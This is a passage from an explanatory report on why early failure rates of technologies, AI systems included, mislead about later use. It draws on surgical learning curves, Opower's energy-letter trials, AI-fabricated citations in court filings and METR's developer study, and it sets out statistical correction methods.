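The same survey found an injury rate of 0.9% for teams that had done fewer than 150 operations in three years and 0.3% for those that had done more than 450. The survey compared different teams rather than the same teams over time, so practice may not be the only cause of the difference. The busier teams' injuries more often involved an inflamed gallbladder, which makes the operation riskier. Nuzzo and colleagues think less busy teams were more cautious with such patients and switched to open surgery more readily. If so, the gap between teams operating on similar patients would be even wider.

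### When early failure rates are too high

Early failure rates overstate later ones when the early users go on to do most of the later work and are still learning how to prevent the failure. Surgeons improved greatly with practice, but individual Bing Copilot users changed little over six months, so there is less reason to expect their failure rate to fall.

Better methods can lower the injury rate for both beginners and experts. In Washington State, the rate was 2.0 per 1,000 when surgeons X-rayed the bile ducts during the operation and 3.3 when they did not. But surgeons chose when to take the X-ray, and routine use made no significant difference in Italy. Good evidence is hard to get because injuries are rare. Pucher and colleagues calculate that a trial would need almost 17,000 patients in each group to detect a drop from 0.3% to 0.15%.

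Later surgeons also had better training. By about 2000, American surgeons typically did more than 50 keyhole gallbladder removals during residency. In Archer and colleagues' survey, surgeons who had learned the operation after residency had 40% of their injuries in their first 50 operations, compared with 22% for those who had learned it during residency. After accounting for the number of operations, surgeons who had learned it after residency were still 39% more likely to report at least one injury. In a small Japanese study cited by Gibbs and Auerbach, eight surgeons who had started with ten supervised operations later had major complications in 0.5% of cases, compared with 2% for eight who had only two observed sessions.

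These improvements lower the overall rate only if the work does not get harder to the same degree. Guidelines advised beginners to start with carefully selected patients, so the early injury rates were high even though the cases were fairly easy. The mix of tasks can change quickly in other fields too, as it did when debugging's share of Claude Code sessions fell.

### When new users keep the average up

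Every user can improve while the average failure rate stays the same, if enough beginners keep arriving. Suppose that each surgeon does 50 operations a year and that the Belgian rates apply, 1.3% in the first year and 0.35% afterwards. If the number of surgeons doubles every year, half of them are always in their first year, and the average stays at about 0.83%. If the number grows by 10% a year, about 9% are beginners and the average is 0.44%. Once nobody new joins, the average falls to 0.35% within a year.

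The average failure rate can also stay high because most people use a technology too rarely to get good at it. Between 2010 and 2019, the robotic version grew from 0.1% to 5.2% of gallbladder removals among Medicare patients. Sheetz and colleagues found that 87% of the surgeons who tried it did fewer than ten, although a surgeon would need to do 300 to 450 to match the injury rate of ordinary keyhole surgery. The exact number is uncertain because so few surgeons came close to it.

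Over the decade, Kalata and colleagues found injuries needing major repair in 0.7% of robotic operations and 0.2% of ordinary keyhole ones. The robotic rate fell only from 0.7% in 2013 (14 injuries) to 0.5% in 2019 (29 injuries). Inexperience may not be the whole reason. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* suggests that robotic patients may be more complex. When Kalata and colleagues used regional differences in robotic surgery to reduce such bias, the rates were closer, at 0.4% and 0.2%. Hospitals that did the most robotic operations still had a rate of 0.6%.

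The review *Robotic Cholecystectomy* cites later studies in which experienced surgeons caused major injuries in only 0.0–0.1% of robotic operations. A practised surgeon may achieve those rates, but a patient whose surgeon has done five robotic operations faces a different risk.

A new version of a technology can turn experienced users back into beginners, as the robot did to surgeons, most of whom already knew how to remove a gallbladder. Gibbs and Auerbach describe the same problem with a keyhole operation for acid reflux. Most surgeons who took it up already had basic keyhole skills, yet they needed another 25 to 30 operations to become proficient.

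## Home energy reports: early sites as predictors of later ones

*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, by the economist Hunt Allcott (2015), directly tests whether the first organisations to adopt a programme are a good guide to later adopters. It studies American energy-saving letters and compares early and later sites over the first year of each, so practice can't explain its results as it explains much of the fall in surgeons' injury rates.

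Opower sends the letters, called Home Energy Reports, on behalf of electricity companies. A bar chart compares the household's electricity use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in homes of similar size, and a second page gives tips for using less. Households receive the letters unless they call to cancel, and about 0.6% cancel in the first year, so volunteering has almost no effect on which households take part.

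By February 2013, 58 electricity companies had started 111 randomised trials of the letters. The trials covered 8.6 million households, about one in twelve in the United States. Each trial counts as one site, and some companies ran several, each with a different group of customers. Households at each site were randomly assigned to receive the letters or not, so comparing the two groups gives a reliable estimate of the savings there.

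Allcott had detailed records for the 508,295 households in the first ten sites. He used them to predict the average saving at the other 101 in two ways. In the linear method, he estimated how much each household characteristic raised or lowered savings, then adjusted the early average for differences between early and later households. In the other, he reweighted the early households so that their average characteristics matched those of the later ones. All the figures allow for differences in how often the letters arrived:

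| | Electricity saved in the first year |
|---|---|
| First ten sites, measured | 1.67% |
| Later 101 sites, predicted by reweighting | 1.66% |
| Later 101 sites, predicted by the linear method | 1.92% |
| Later 101 sites, measured | 1.26% |

The first prediction was too high by about a third and the second by about half. In a programme covering every large American electricity company, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560–920 million.

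### Why household data did not remove the error

Allcott considered twelve characteristics, including income, education, the age of the house and whether the household rented. Four of them clearly affected savings: electricity use compared with neighbours, electric heating, having a pool, and house size. Electric heating was more common at the later sites, and households with it saved about one percentage point more, so the linear method raised the prediction by about a quarter of a point. The true figure was lower than the early average, so using that average unadjusted would have given a smaller error.

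He had only averages for the later households, so more detailed records might have improved his predictions. To check, he predicted the result at each of the first ten sites from the other nine, using full household data for all ten. The typical error was 0.58 points with the linear method and only slightly smaller with more elaborate methods. Predictions that ignored household characteristics did better than any of these, with a typical error of 0.41 points.

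Household data can't show the effect of anything that is the same for everyone at a site, such as the type of company that supplies the electricity. A family that buys from a local cooperative may trust its supplier more, and so may take the letters more seriously, than a family with the same house, income and heating that buys from a large investor-owned company. Across the 111 sites, customers of investor-owned companies saved about half a percentage point less than customers of cooperatives and similar non-profit suppliers, after Allcott adjusted for several other differences between companies.

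A pattern among households can be the opposite of the pattern among sites. Electricity companies in areas that voted more Democratic tended to get larger savings, but within the first ten sites, more Democratic neighbourhoods often saved less, probably because they had more renters, lower incomes and lower electricity use. An analyst who used the neighbourhood pattern to predict savings in a more conservative part of the country could adjust the estimate in the wrong direction.

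### Which companies joined first, and which households they chose

Savings fell steadily as the programme spread. A site that started a year later saved 0.17 percentage points less on average, and the 46 sites that started after January 2012 saved 1.05%. The decline may have begun before Opower's first site. In an earlier experiment, researchers hung similar comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, and the effects were three to six times as large as those at the first ten sites.

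Part of the decline came from which electricity companies joined first. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 companies to sign up the first ten, starting with people they knew. The companies that agreed tended to serve richer and more environmentally minded customers, who responded more to the letters. Hardly anyone had picked the early sites for that reason, and according to Opower's president, neither his company nor the first electricity companies to join knew where the letters would work best. Investor-owned companies mostly waited until others had shown that the programme worked or until states required them to save energy.

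Companies chose which of their own households to send reports to first. Many began with heavy users, who have more electricity to save and compare less favorably with their neighbors. When a company expanded to another group of customers, the new site saved 0.09 percentage points less than the previous one. Differences in electricity use explain about a third of that drop. The drop might have been larger if every company had expanded, because those that expected poor results may have chosen not to.

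The choice of companies seems to matter more for the overall decline than the order of sites within each company. Adjusting for that order left the yearly fall almost unchanged, partly because later companies also started with heavy users. Adjusting for the companies' size, ownership, customers and other characteristics reduced the fall by just under a third and left the rest unexplained.

The bias from selection can also change direction. Investor-owned companies were under-represented among the first ten sites, which made early savings look too high. By 2013 they made up 74% of Opower's partners, compared with 15% of other large electricity companies, so their over-representation now lowered the average saving relative to what a national programme would achieve. Other differences still raised it. Even with data from 111 sites, adjusting for all the measured differences reduced the predicted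 national saving from $1.80 billion to $1.45 billion a year.

### Why half a million households give only ten observations

If every household saved electricity for its own reasons, half a million of them would give a very precise estimate. But households at the same site share an electricity company, a climate and a local culture. Ten sites provide ten observations of anything that differs only between sites, however many households each one contains. For sites of equal size, chosen at random, the uncertainty has two parts:

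> variance of the average = (variance between sites ÷ number of sites) + (variance within sites ÷ number of households)

Adding households at the same sites shrinks only the second part. Allcott's figures show how much this matters. Counting only the chance variation among households, the standard error of the ten-site average, which measures its likely sampling error, was 0.06 percentage points. But the ten sites' savings had a standard deviation of 0.40 points. Treating the sites as a random sample gives

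> standard error = 0.40 ÷ √10 ≈ 0.13

which is twice as large. With an unlimited number of households at the same ten sites, the standard error would fall only to about 0.11. With forty random sites of similar size, it would fall to about 0.06.

The range of savings a forecaster would think plausible depends on the choice of standard error. A standard error based on the number of households gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.55–1.79% for average savings, while one based on the number of sites gives about 1.4–2.0%. The later sites saved 1.26%, which is below both intervals. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, but it still depends on the assumption that the early sites were a random sample.

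Adding more early adopters doesn't fix this second problem. The first 65 sites saved about 1.5% on average, which is 0.18 percentage points above the average for all 111. Ten sites chosen at random would typically have come closer, missing the overall average by about 0.13 points, given how much the sites varied.

Adjusting for site characteristics is the obvious remedy, but learning which ones matter takes many sites. In Allcott's data, such adjustments were unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites. Also, 61 of the 101 later sites had combinations of characteristics outside the range of the first ten, and predictions for these 61 had larger errors.

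### A failure rate from a few firms

The same problem arises when an AI developer estimates a failure rate from many sessions at a few firms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five firms each contribute 200,000 sessions and have failure rates of 1%, 2%, 4%, 5% and 8%. The average is 4%. Treating the million sessions as independent gives a 95% interval of 3.96–4.04%. Treating the five firms as a random sample gives roughly 0.6–7.4%. For predicting the average rate at other firms, the million sessions are about as informative as one session from each of 250 randomly chosen firms.

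Ten million sessions from the same five firms would barely narrow the wider interval. Detailed information about each employee's job and each request would barely narrow it either, if failures depend on whether the firm has engineers who maintain the system or managers who insist on checking its output. If the five firms bought the product early because they had such people, even the wider interval may miss the average among later customers. Penda's trials in Nairobi have a similar weakness, because their thousands of patients all attended clinics run by one organisation.

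The analogy between Opower and AI is limited because Allcott measured a benefit, and a site with small savings has not failed in the way a chatbot fails when it gives a wrong dose. The error he found in predicting later sites from early ones doesn't show how large the error in an AI failure rate would be, and the two errors could be in opposite directions.

Some evidence suggests that the same problem occurs with serious failures. Allcott describes two large trials of surgery on the carotid artery in the neck, which admitted only experienced hospitals and surgeons that had low death rates for the operation. After the trials found the surgery fairly effective, its use nearly doubled. Wennberg and colleagues later found significantly higher death rates at hospitals that had not taken part, so drugs might have been the better choice for some patients.

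The letters also barely changed over the years, so the study isolates selection unusually well. Opower's managers thought the letters were, if anything, improving slightly, and Allcott found no significant trend in how often companies sent them. He also found no sign that the economic downturn explained the decline. AI models, by contrast, may change several times a year. AI users also usually decide for themselves whether and how to use a product, so there is selection among individuals as well as among firms.

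Early trials still have some value. When Allcott ignored the control groups and compared households' electricity use before and after the letters, allowing for the weather, he estimated savings of 2.92% at the first ten sites, far above the true 1.67%. A commentary published by the World Bank points out that such estimates are much more misleading than using the early trials to predict results at later sites. An AI developer may learn more from a careful experiment at another firm than from a crude before-and-after comparison at the firm in question.

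### Later research

*Social norms and energy conservation beyond the US* (Andor, Gerster and colleagues, 2020) reports a large randomised trial in Germany, where the letters had considerably smaller effects than in the United States. A conference version of the paper estimated that avoiding a ton of carbon emissions this way costs about $500 in Germany, compared with as little as $25 in the United States. Part of that gap reflects lower electricity use and cleaner power in most other industrialised countries, rather than weaker responses to the letters. The trial fits Allcott's warning about applying results to new places, but it doesn't test whether early adopters within a country differ from later ones.

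Selection among households returns when people have to volunteer. *Paternalism, Autonomy, or Both?* (2021), a study of another energy-saving experiment, surveyed a random sample of 2,070 customers who had not taken part. Participants used more electricity than these customers, had higher incomes and were more interested in saving energy. The difference in interest was small (0.13 points on a five-point scale), and the survey can't show how much the non-participants would have saved if they had joined.

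Governments select early sites in similar ways. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2025) studied China's policy trials since 1980 and found that most took place in favourable locations. The working-paper version puts the share at more than 80%, judged by local economic development. Local politicians also put extra effort and resources into making the trials succeed, and nobody could repeat this when the policies went nationwide. Choosing the locations at random would not remove this second problem, because officials would still know they were running a trial.

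Other researchers have tried to choose better sites from the start. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) describes grouping similar sites, choosing at random within each group, and replacing any site that refuses with another from the same group. For trials with room for only a few sites, *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (2024) offers a way to choose them deliberately, so that each place where the policy might later apply has a reasonably similar site in the trial. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead describes picking sites to limit the worst-case error from particular differences that researchers fear will distort the result.

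Both deliberate methods require informative data about the sites before the trial begins. This is a serious constraint because the characteristics Allcott could measure explained less than a third of the decline in savings. Choosing sites at random can also balance characteristics that nobody has measured, but only if there are enough sites and the reluctant ones agree to take part.

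## How to correct an early failure rate

Analysts usually correct an unrepresentative early failure rate by reweighting, a method that failed to predict results at Opower's later sites from the first ten. The arithmetic is simple, but reweighting requires data that few developers collect and assumptions that the early data can't test. When the early data omit whole kinds of use, an analyst can only give a range or collect new data.

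### The procedure

To correct an early failure rate, an analyst should:

1. define the failure, the unit of exposure and the target population;
2. divide use into groups that probably fail at different rates;
3. estimate each group's failure rate from the early data;
4. estimate each group's share of use in the target population;
5. multiply each rate by its target share and add up the results.

As a formula:

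> corrected failure rate = sum over groups of (share of target use × early failure rate in the group)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sells an assistant for drafting court documents. A failure is a finished draft that cites a non-existent case, and the exposure is the number of finished drafts. Lawyers produce 90% of the early drafts and fail in 2% of them. People representing themselves produce 10% and fail in 12%, so the early rate is 3%. If self-represented people later produce 60% of the drafts, the corrected rate is

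> 0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 12% = 8%

A characteristic needs adjusting for only if it differs between early and target users and affects the failure rate. *Examining the effect of universal testing and treatment strategies for HIV prevention* uses similar criteria to apply the results of a trial in Zambia and South Africa to a wider population, then checks that the reweighted participants resemble that population. It also gives extra weight to participants who stayed in the trial but resembled those who dropped out. This only partly corrects survivorship bias, because it works only if the differences between those who left and those who stayed were recorded.

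Groups become too small when many characteristics matter. Five characteristics with four levels each give 1,024 groups. Cole and Stuart (2010), in *Generalizing Evidence From Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations*, avoided this problem by using a statistical model to estimate how likely each kind of person was to be in a trial. They then weighted participants by the inverse of that probability, so a participant with a 50% chance of inclusion counts twice and one with a 10% chance counts ten times. They tried the method on an HIV treatment trial of 1,156 American adults.

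### Court filings: failures without exposure

Real data on AI in court are much less complete than the example. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material, mostly citations to cases that don't exist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had 2,334 entries by November 2026. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counts 1,058 American cases in the database at the start of June, about 60% involving self-represented litigants and 40% lawyers.

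These counts don't show which group fails more often, because they omit how many AI-assisted filings each group made. Lee (2026) gives a similar warning about his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, in which 64% of entries involve self-represented litigants and 18% involve lawyers.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, provide part of the missing exposure data. Excluding prisoners' cases, self-represented cases made up 16.8% of American federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with a long-run average of about 11%. *The New Pro Se* gives a similar figure, 16.94%. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy can't prove AI caused the rise, but the share is useful as a denominator even if it didn't.

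Dividing each group's share of fabrication cases by its share of lawsuits suggests that self-represented people are caught about seven times as often per lawsuit as lawyers. But they may also use AI more. Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and found AI-generated text in 18% of those from early 2026. That total is compatible with very different patterns of use:

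| AI use in self-represented complaints | AI use in lawyers' complaints | Self-represented failure rate per AI-assisted complaint, relative to lawyers' |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 18% | 7.4 times |
| 60% | 9.5% | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 3.5% | 0.3 times |

The calculation is crude because it combines fabrication cases from all American courts with lawsuits from federal courts only, and it treats complaints as typical of all filings. Still, the same counts could mean that self-represented people are much worse than lawyers at using AI, about as good, or considerably better.

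The chance of discovery probably also differs between lawyers and self-represented people. With some exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on fabricated material, so a case that settles before anyone checks the citations won't appear. A self-represented person often faces a lawyer who can look up every citation in a commercial database. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* that self-represented people lack access to such databases, which presumably makes them less likely to catch a lawyer's invented case. Coding errors are a smaller problem. Stanford CIS (2025) found that two of the 117 American cases listed under lawyers and paralegals involved self-represented people, and that one was a duplicate.

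Trends are equally hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models. He may be right, and the counts may even understate the improvement if AI use is growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But Charlotin relies partly on referrals, so recent quarters may still be incomplete, and judges may mention fabricated citations less often as such citations become familiar.

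Charlotin also told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". That is hard to judge without knowing how many AI-assisted filings there are and how many fabrications courts miss. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that specialised legal tools seem more reliable than mainstream chatbots, based on the data, but specialised tools could appear in fewer cases because fewer people use them.

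### What reweighting assumes

Even with complete exposure data, reweighting is valid only if early and later users in the same group fail at the same rate. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, examine when this kind of assumption is justified. They imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply to New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, researchers can average the effects for each age using New York's ages:

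> effect in New York = sum over ages of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers of that age)

This formula can fail if researchers use a stand-in for age, such as language skill. New Yorkers might have better language skills because they are older, or because they learn languages earlier in life. If they learn earlier and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the Los Angeles result needs no adjustment, and reweighting by language skill would introduce an error. Researchers can't tell from language skill alone which explanation is right.

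AI developers often rely on stand-ins for the user traits that affect failure rates. Suppose users of the drafting assistant fail 2% of the time if they know how to check a citation and 12% if they don't, but the company records only account type. Among early users, 90% of those with business accounts know how to check, compared with 40% of those with personal accounts, so the two groups fail 3% and 8% of the time. Business accounts produce 80% of drafts at first, which makes the overall failure rate 4%. When their share later falls to 30%, reweighting by account type predicts an overall rate of 6.5%.

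If the shift happened because small law firms moved their lawyers to cheaper personal accounts, the users are the same people and the true rate is still 4%. If it happened because newcomers opened personal accounts and only 10% of personal users now know how to check, the true rate is 8.6%. To find out which happened, the company would need to ask users about their skills or test them.

Pearl and Bareinboim also warn about characteristics that the treatment changes. For example, the target mix of tasks should be the mix people will have once they use the product. A survey of their current work may be a poor guide to that mix, because people take on different work when they have AI.

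Pearl and Bareinboim make such assumptions explicit by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and marking every place where the two populations might differ. An analyst who leaves a place unmarked is claiming that it works the same way in both. An analyst who can't justify leaving anything unmarked can't carry the early results over to the target population.

The analyst may also know that a characteristic affects the failure rate without knowing how common it will be among later users. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* describes ways to test how much this uncertainty matters. In the drafting example, the corrected rate is 5% if self-represented people produce 30% of later drafts and 10% if they produce 80%. If the company could accept either rate, it doesn't need a better forecast of who its users will be.

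Reweighting also requires overlap between early and target uses. Medical trials often lack the equivalent overlap between participants and the wider population of patients. *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials using Inverse Probability of Sampling Weights* (Buchanan, Hudgens and colleagues, 2018) discusses how to apply HIV trial results to that wider population. It cites research in which 28–68% of the HIV-positive women in one long-running study would have been ineligible for trials.

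When overlap is thin, a few early users represent a large part of the target population and can swing the result, so researchers often limit their influence. *Effect of antihypertensive medication reduction on short-term blood pressure control* reweights a trial to match patients in ordinary practice, and truncates estimated chances of inclusion below 1% so that no participant counts too heavily. *Estimating the impact of stimulant use on initiation of buprenorphine* trims the top and bottom 1% of weights. Both methods stabilize the estimate but leave part of the original bias, because they give the kinds of user rarest among early adopters less weight than their share of the target population requires.

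### Bounds when some uses are unobserved

Weights can't help with a kind of use that never occurred. Suppose that the kinds of use in the early data fail 3% of the time and will make up 60% of target use, while nobody has observed the other 40%. The unobserved uses might never fail or always fail:

> lowest possible rate = 0.60 × 3% + 0.40 × 0% = 1.8%
>
> highest possible rate = 0.60 × 3% + 0.40 × 100% = 41.8%

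More data of the same kind would not narrow this range. The analyst has to observe some of the missing uses or make an assumption about them. If they fail at most five times as often as the observed ones, their rate is at most 15%, and the upper limit becomes

> 0.60 × 3% + 0.40 × 15% = 7.8%

If they also fail at least as often as the observed uses, the overall rate lies between 3% and 7.8%.

Most of this precision comes from assuming a factor of five, and that assumption needs its own evidence. In the Oxford experiment on medical advice, people using a chatbot failed to identify the condition about thirteen times as often as the models did alone. A developer who had tested only the models and assumed a factor of five would have underestimated the users' failure rate by more than half.

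The developer can instead start from the highest acceptable failure rate. If that is 5% overall, the unobserved uses can fail at most (5% − 1.8%) ÷ 0.40, or 8% of the time. Doctors or lawyers who know the new setting may find it easier to judge whether 8% is realistic than to guess the rate.

Even a modest limit on failures can allow a lot of harm. If each failure in the unobserved uses causes ten times as much harm as one in the observed uses, then per thousand uses overall, the observed uses cause 18 units of harm and the unobserved uses could cause up to 600.

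### When nobody has seen a failure

Early tests of a serious failure often find none, which doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent uses is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting that chance to 5% gives an approximate upper limit for p:

> 95% upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a product has had no failures, the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, gives a 95% upper limit on its failure rate of about three divided by the number of uses. After 300 uses without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 uses without a failure.

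Researchers also use the rule to plan safety studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients given a painkiller. If none had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was below 2.4 per thousand. But they expected about 16 cases, because some patients would have liver problems even without the drug. They therefore added comparison groups. AI developers may need a comparison group too, since people also make mistakes without AI.

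The limit of 3 ÷ n is too low if the uses are not independent. Suppose ten people each used a product 30 times, and whether it fails depends entirely on the person. The developer then has ten observations rather than 300, and up to about 26% of people could be at risk. The rule also applies separately to each group. If only 30 of the 300 uses came from novices, the upper limit for novices is about 10%.

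*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers not to rely on a count of zero harms until they have asked how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If users notice only a fifth of failures, 300 uses without a complaint are consistent with a true failure rate of about 5%.

If a side effect never appeared in a drug's trials, regulators tell companies to estimate its frequency with the rule of three rather than from spontaneous reports, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule can make a rare side effect look more common than it is.

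### Collecting the missing data

A developer who can't justify the assumptions has to collect data from people or settings that the early data missed. Each way of doing this has a cost and a blind spot:

| Design | What it adds | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random invitations | People who would not have volunteered | Paying and supporting reluctant users | People who still refuse |
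| Random rollout order | Early sites that resemble later ones | Well-prepared sites may have to wait | Sites that never take part |
| Oversampling novices | A more precise rate for a small group | More failures during testing | Future novices who differ from current ones |
| Supervised trial in the new setting | Uses that have not occurred before | Experts' time | Behaviour without supervision |
| Audit of random sessions | Failures that nobody reported | Skilled reviewers and access to private records | Errors that the records don't reveal |

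The developer can offer the product to people drawn at random from the whole target population. If only 40% accept, the other 60% are still unobserved, and the developer must again calculate bounds. Offering randomly varied payments can reveal something about the people who refuse. Suppose that 30% of people accept when offered $10 and fail in 4% of uses, while 60% accept when offered $100 and fail in 7%. If everyone who would join for $10 would also join for $100, and everyone uses the product equally often, those who joined only for the larger payment fail in 10% of uses. The 40% who refused even $100 may well fail even more often.

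Random rollout order suits products that organisations adopt as a whole. A group with 40 hospitals could draw lots for the first ten, and the other thirty would serve as a comparison until their turn came. The first wave would still provide only ten observations of anything that differs only between hospitals. The draw could also put a badly prepared hospital first, and experience with order entry in Pittsburgh suggests that this is dangerous. The group could reduce that risk by requiring the same training and emergency procedures at every hospital before the draw. But if later hospitals wouldn't get that training, the early rate would again be too low. The developer should avoid changing the software between waves, or at least record which version each hospital used.

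Oversampling gives a more precise estimate for a fixed budget. In the drafting example, a random sample of 1,000 early drafts would contain about 100 from self-represented people, and the corrected rate of 8% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. With 500 drafts from each group, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, and a simple random sample would need nearly 5,000 drafts to match that. The developer must reweight the results, because the raw average would describe a population that is half self-represented. Hicke and Tomlinson, who oversampled heavy Copilot users, attribute some of the noise in WildChat's figures for heavy users to the lack of such sampling.

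A supervised trial is the safest way to observe a new and dangerous kind of use, and it can provide both a failure rate with supervision and an estimate of the rate without it. If supervising doctors stop 30 errors in 1,000 consultations and miss two, the rate with supervision is 0.2%. The rate without supervision could be as high as 3.2%, or lower if patients would have caught some of the errors themselves. But patients may trust the AI more or describe their symptoms more carefully when they know a doctor is watching, so the last step of the trial should be to reduce supervision gradually, starting where mistakes are easiest to reverse.

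Reviewers can find invisible failures by auditing sessions whether or not users complained. Suppose that users complain in 5% of sessions. Reviewers examine 200 sessions with complaints and find real failures in 80% of them, then examine 200 without complaints and find failures in 10%. The overall failure rate is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 10%, or 13.5%, which is well over twice the 5% complaint rate.

Automated reviewers make audits cheaper, but they also make mistakes. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and asked models with search tools to find them. The best system, based on GPT-5, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its combined score for completeness and accuracy implies that only about 40% of the errors it flagged were real. It caught 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because it lacked access to the necessary records. A person would need to check the flagged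 errors and a random sample of the citations that the system passed.

### METR's recruitment problem

Random assignment doesn't remove selection from an experiment if people decide whether to take part, as METR found when it tried to measure how AI affects programmers' speed. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. It began a larger experiment that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

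Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR (2026) reports that some declined to join its study for this reason, and that 30–50% of participants withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

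METR estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers from the original study (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). It considers these results unreliable and thinks the true savings are probably larger. Even a few missing tasks could change the average a lot. If new recruits withheld a tenth of their tasks, and AI saved 90% on those and 4% on the rest, the average saving per task would be 12.6%.

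Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that developers submitted. Some selection also happened after assignment, because developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one developer finished none of their no-AI tasks.

The same problem would affect an experiment on failures, though the direction of the error is less clear. If developers withhold tasks that AI does easily, the AI failure rate on the remaining tasks will be too high. If the most enthusiastic developers stay away and are also the most skilled, the participants will fail more often than the developers who use AI most.

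*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent analysis, tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers by reweighting. It estimated a speedup of about 20%, but used assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large speedup. The estimate is therefore better evidence of how much selection could matter than of the true effect.

METR is considering several changes. More people might accept the rules if the experiments were shorter and paid more. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would prevent developers from withholding any, but the tasks might not resemble their real work. Assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it would reduce selective withholding of tasks, but even more developers might refuse to take part, and the experiment would be less able to detect an effect. METR could also observe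 developers' ordinary work, which would avoid the refusals but provide no randomized comparison.

A developer who only wants to know how often an AI product fails may not need a comparison group without AI, so every participant could use the product. A comparison group is necessary only to find out whether AI causes more failures than the alternative.

### Estimates for a model that has changed

The model may have changed by the time a developer has corrected a failure rate. The developer should therefore report the model version and the dates of the data with every estimate. The developer can also save a set of tasks and run them on each version to separate changes in the model from changes in the users.

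Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and checked more than 8,000 legal citations against legal databases. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were fabricated, compared with 1.23% from GPT-4o in mid-2024 and 6.57% from GPT-5.1. Because the requests stayed the same, a change in users can't explain the rise between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. Projecting the earlier improvement forward would have greatly underestimated GPT-5.1's fabrication rate.

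This result doesn't contradict Charlotin's view that better models explain the decline in cases during 2026, because GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025. Running the same requests on the models people used in 2026 would directly test his explanation.

Whether errors are counted per citation or per document also matters, because newer models cite more cases per document. Suppose GPT-4o writes 8 citations per document and GPT-5.1 writes 14. If errors are independent, about 9% of GPT-4o's documents and 61% of GPT-5.1's would contain at least one fabricated citation. Liu and colleagues also counted only non-existent cases and mismatched names. A newer model might make fewer of these errors but misrepresent real cases more often.

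Replaying saved tasks on a new model can update an early failure rate without a new study of users. Suppose self-represented users of the drafting assistant failed 12% of the time with the old model. On a saved set of their requests, the old model fails 10% of the time and the new one 5%. Since the new model fails half as often, the corrected rate for these users is 6%. If the lawyers' rate stays at 2%, the overall rate falls from 8% to 4.4%. This assumes users catch the same proportion of errors with both models, which may be wrong if the new model's errors are more convincing.

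The saved tasks also become outdated, because people ask for different things as models improve. Liu and colleagues based their requests on documents that courts had flagged for fabricated citations, so their rates may not apply to ordinary legal work. Longer conversations are hard to replay because the user's second message responded to the old model's first answer. For these, the developer can keep the old version running for a small random share of users during the first weeks of an update and compare the two groups. The drawback is that some people continue to use the worse model for a while.
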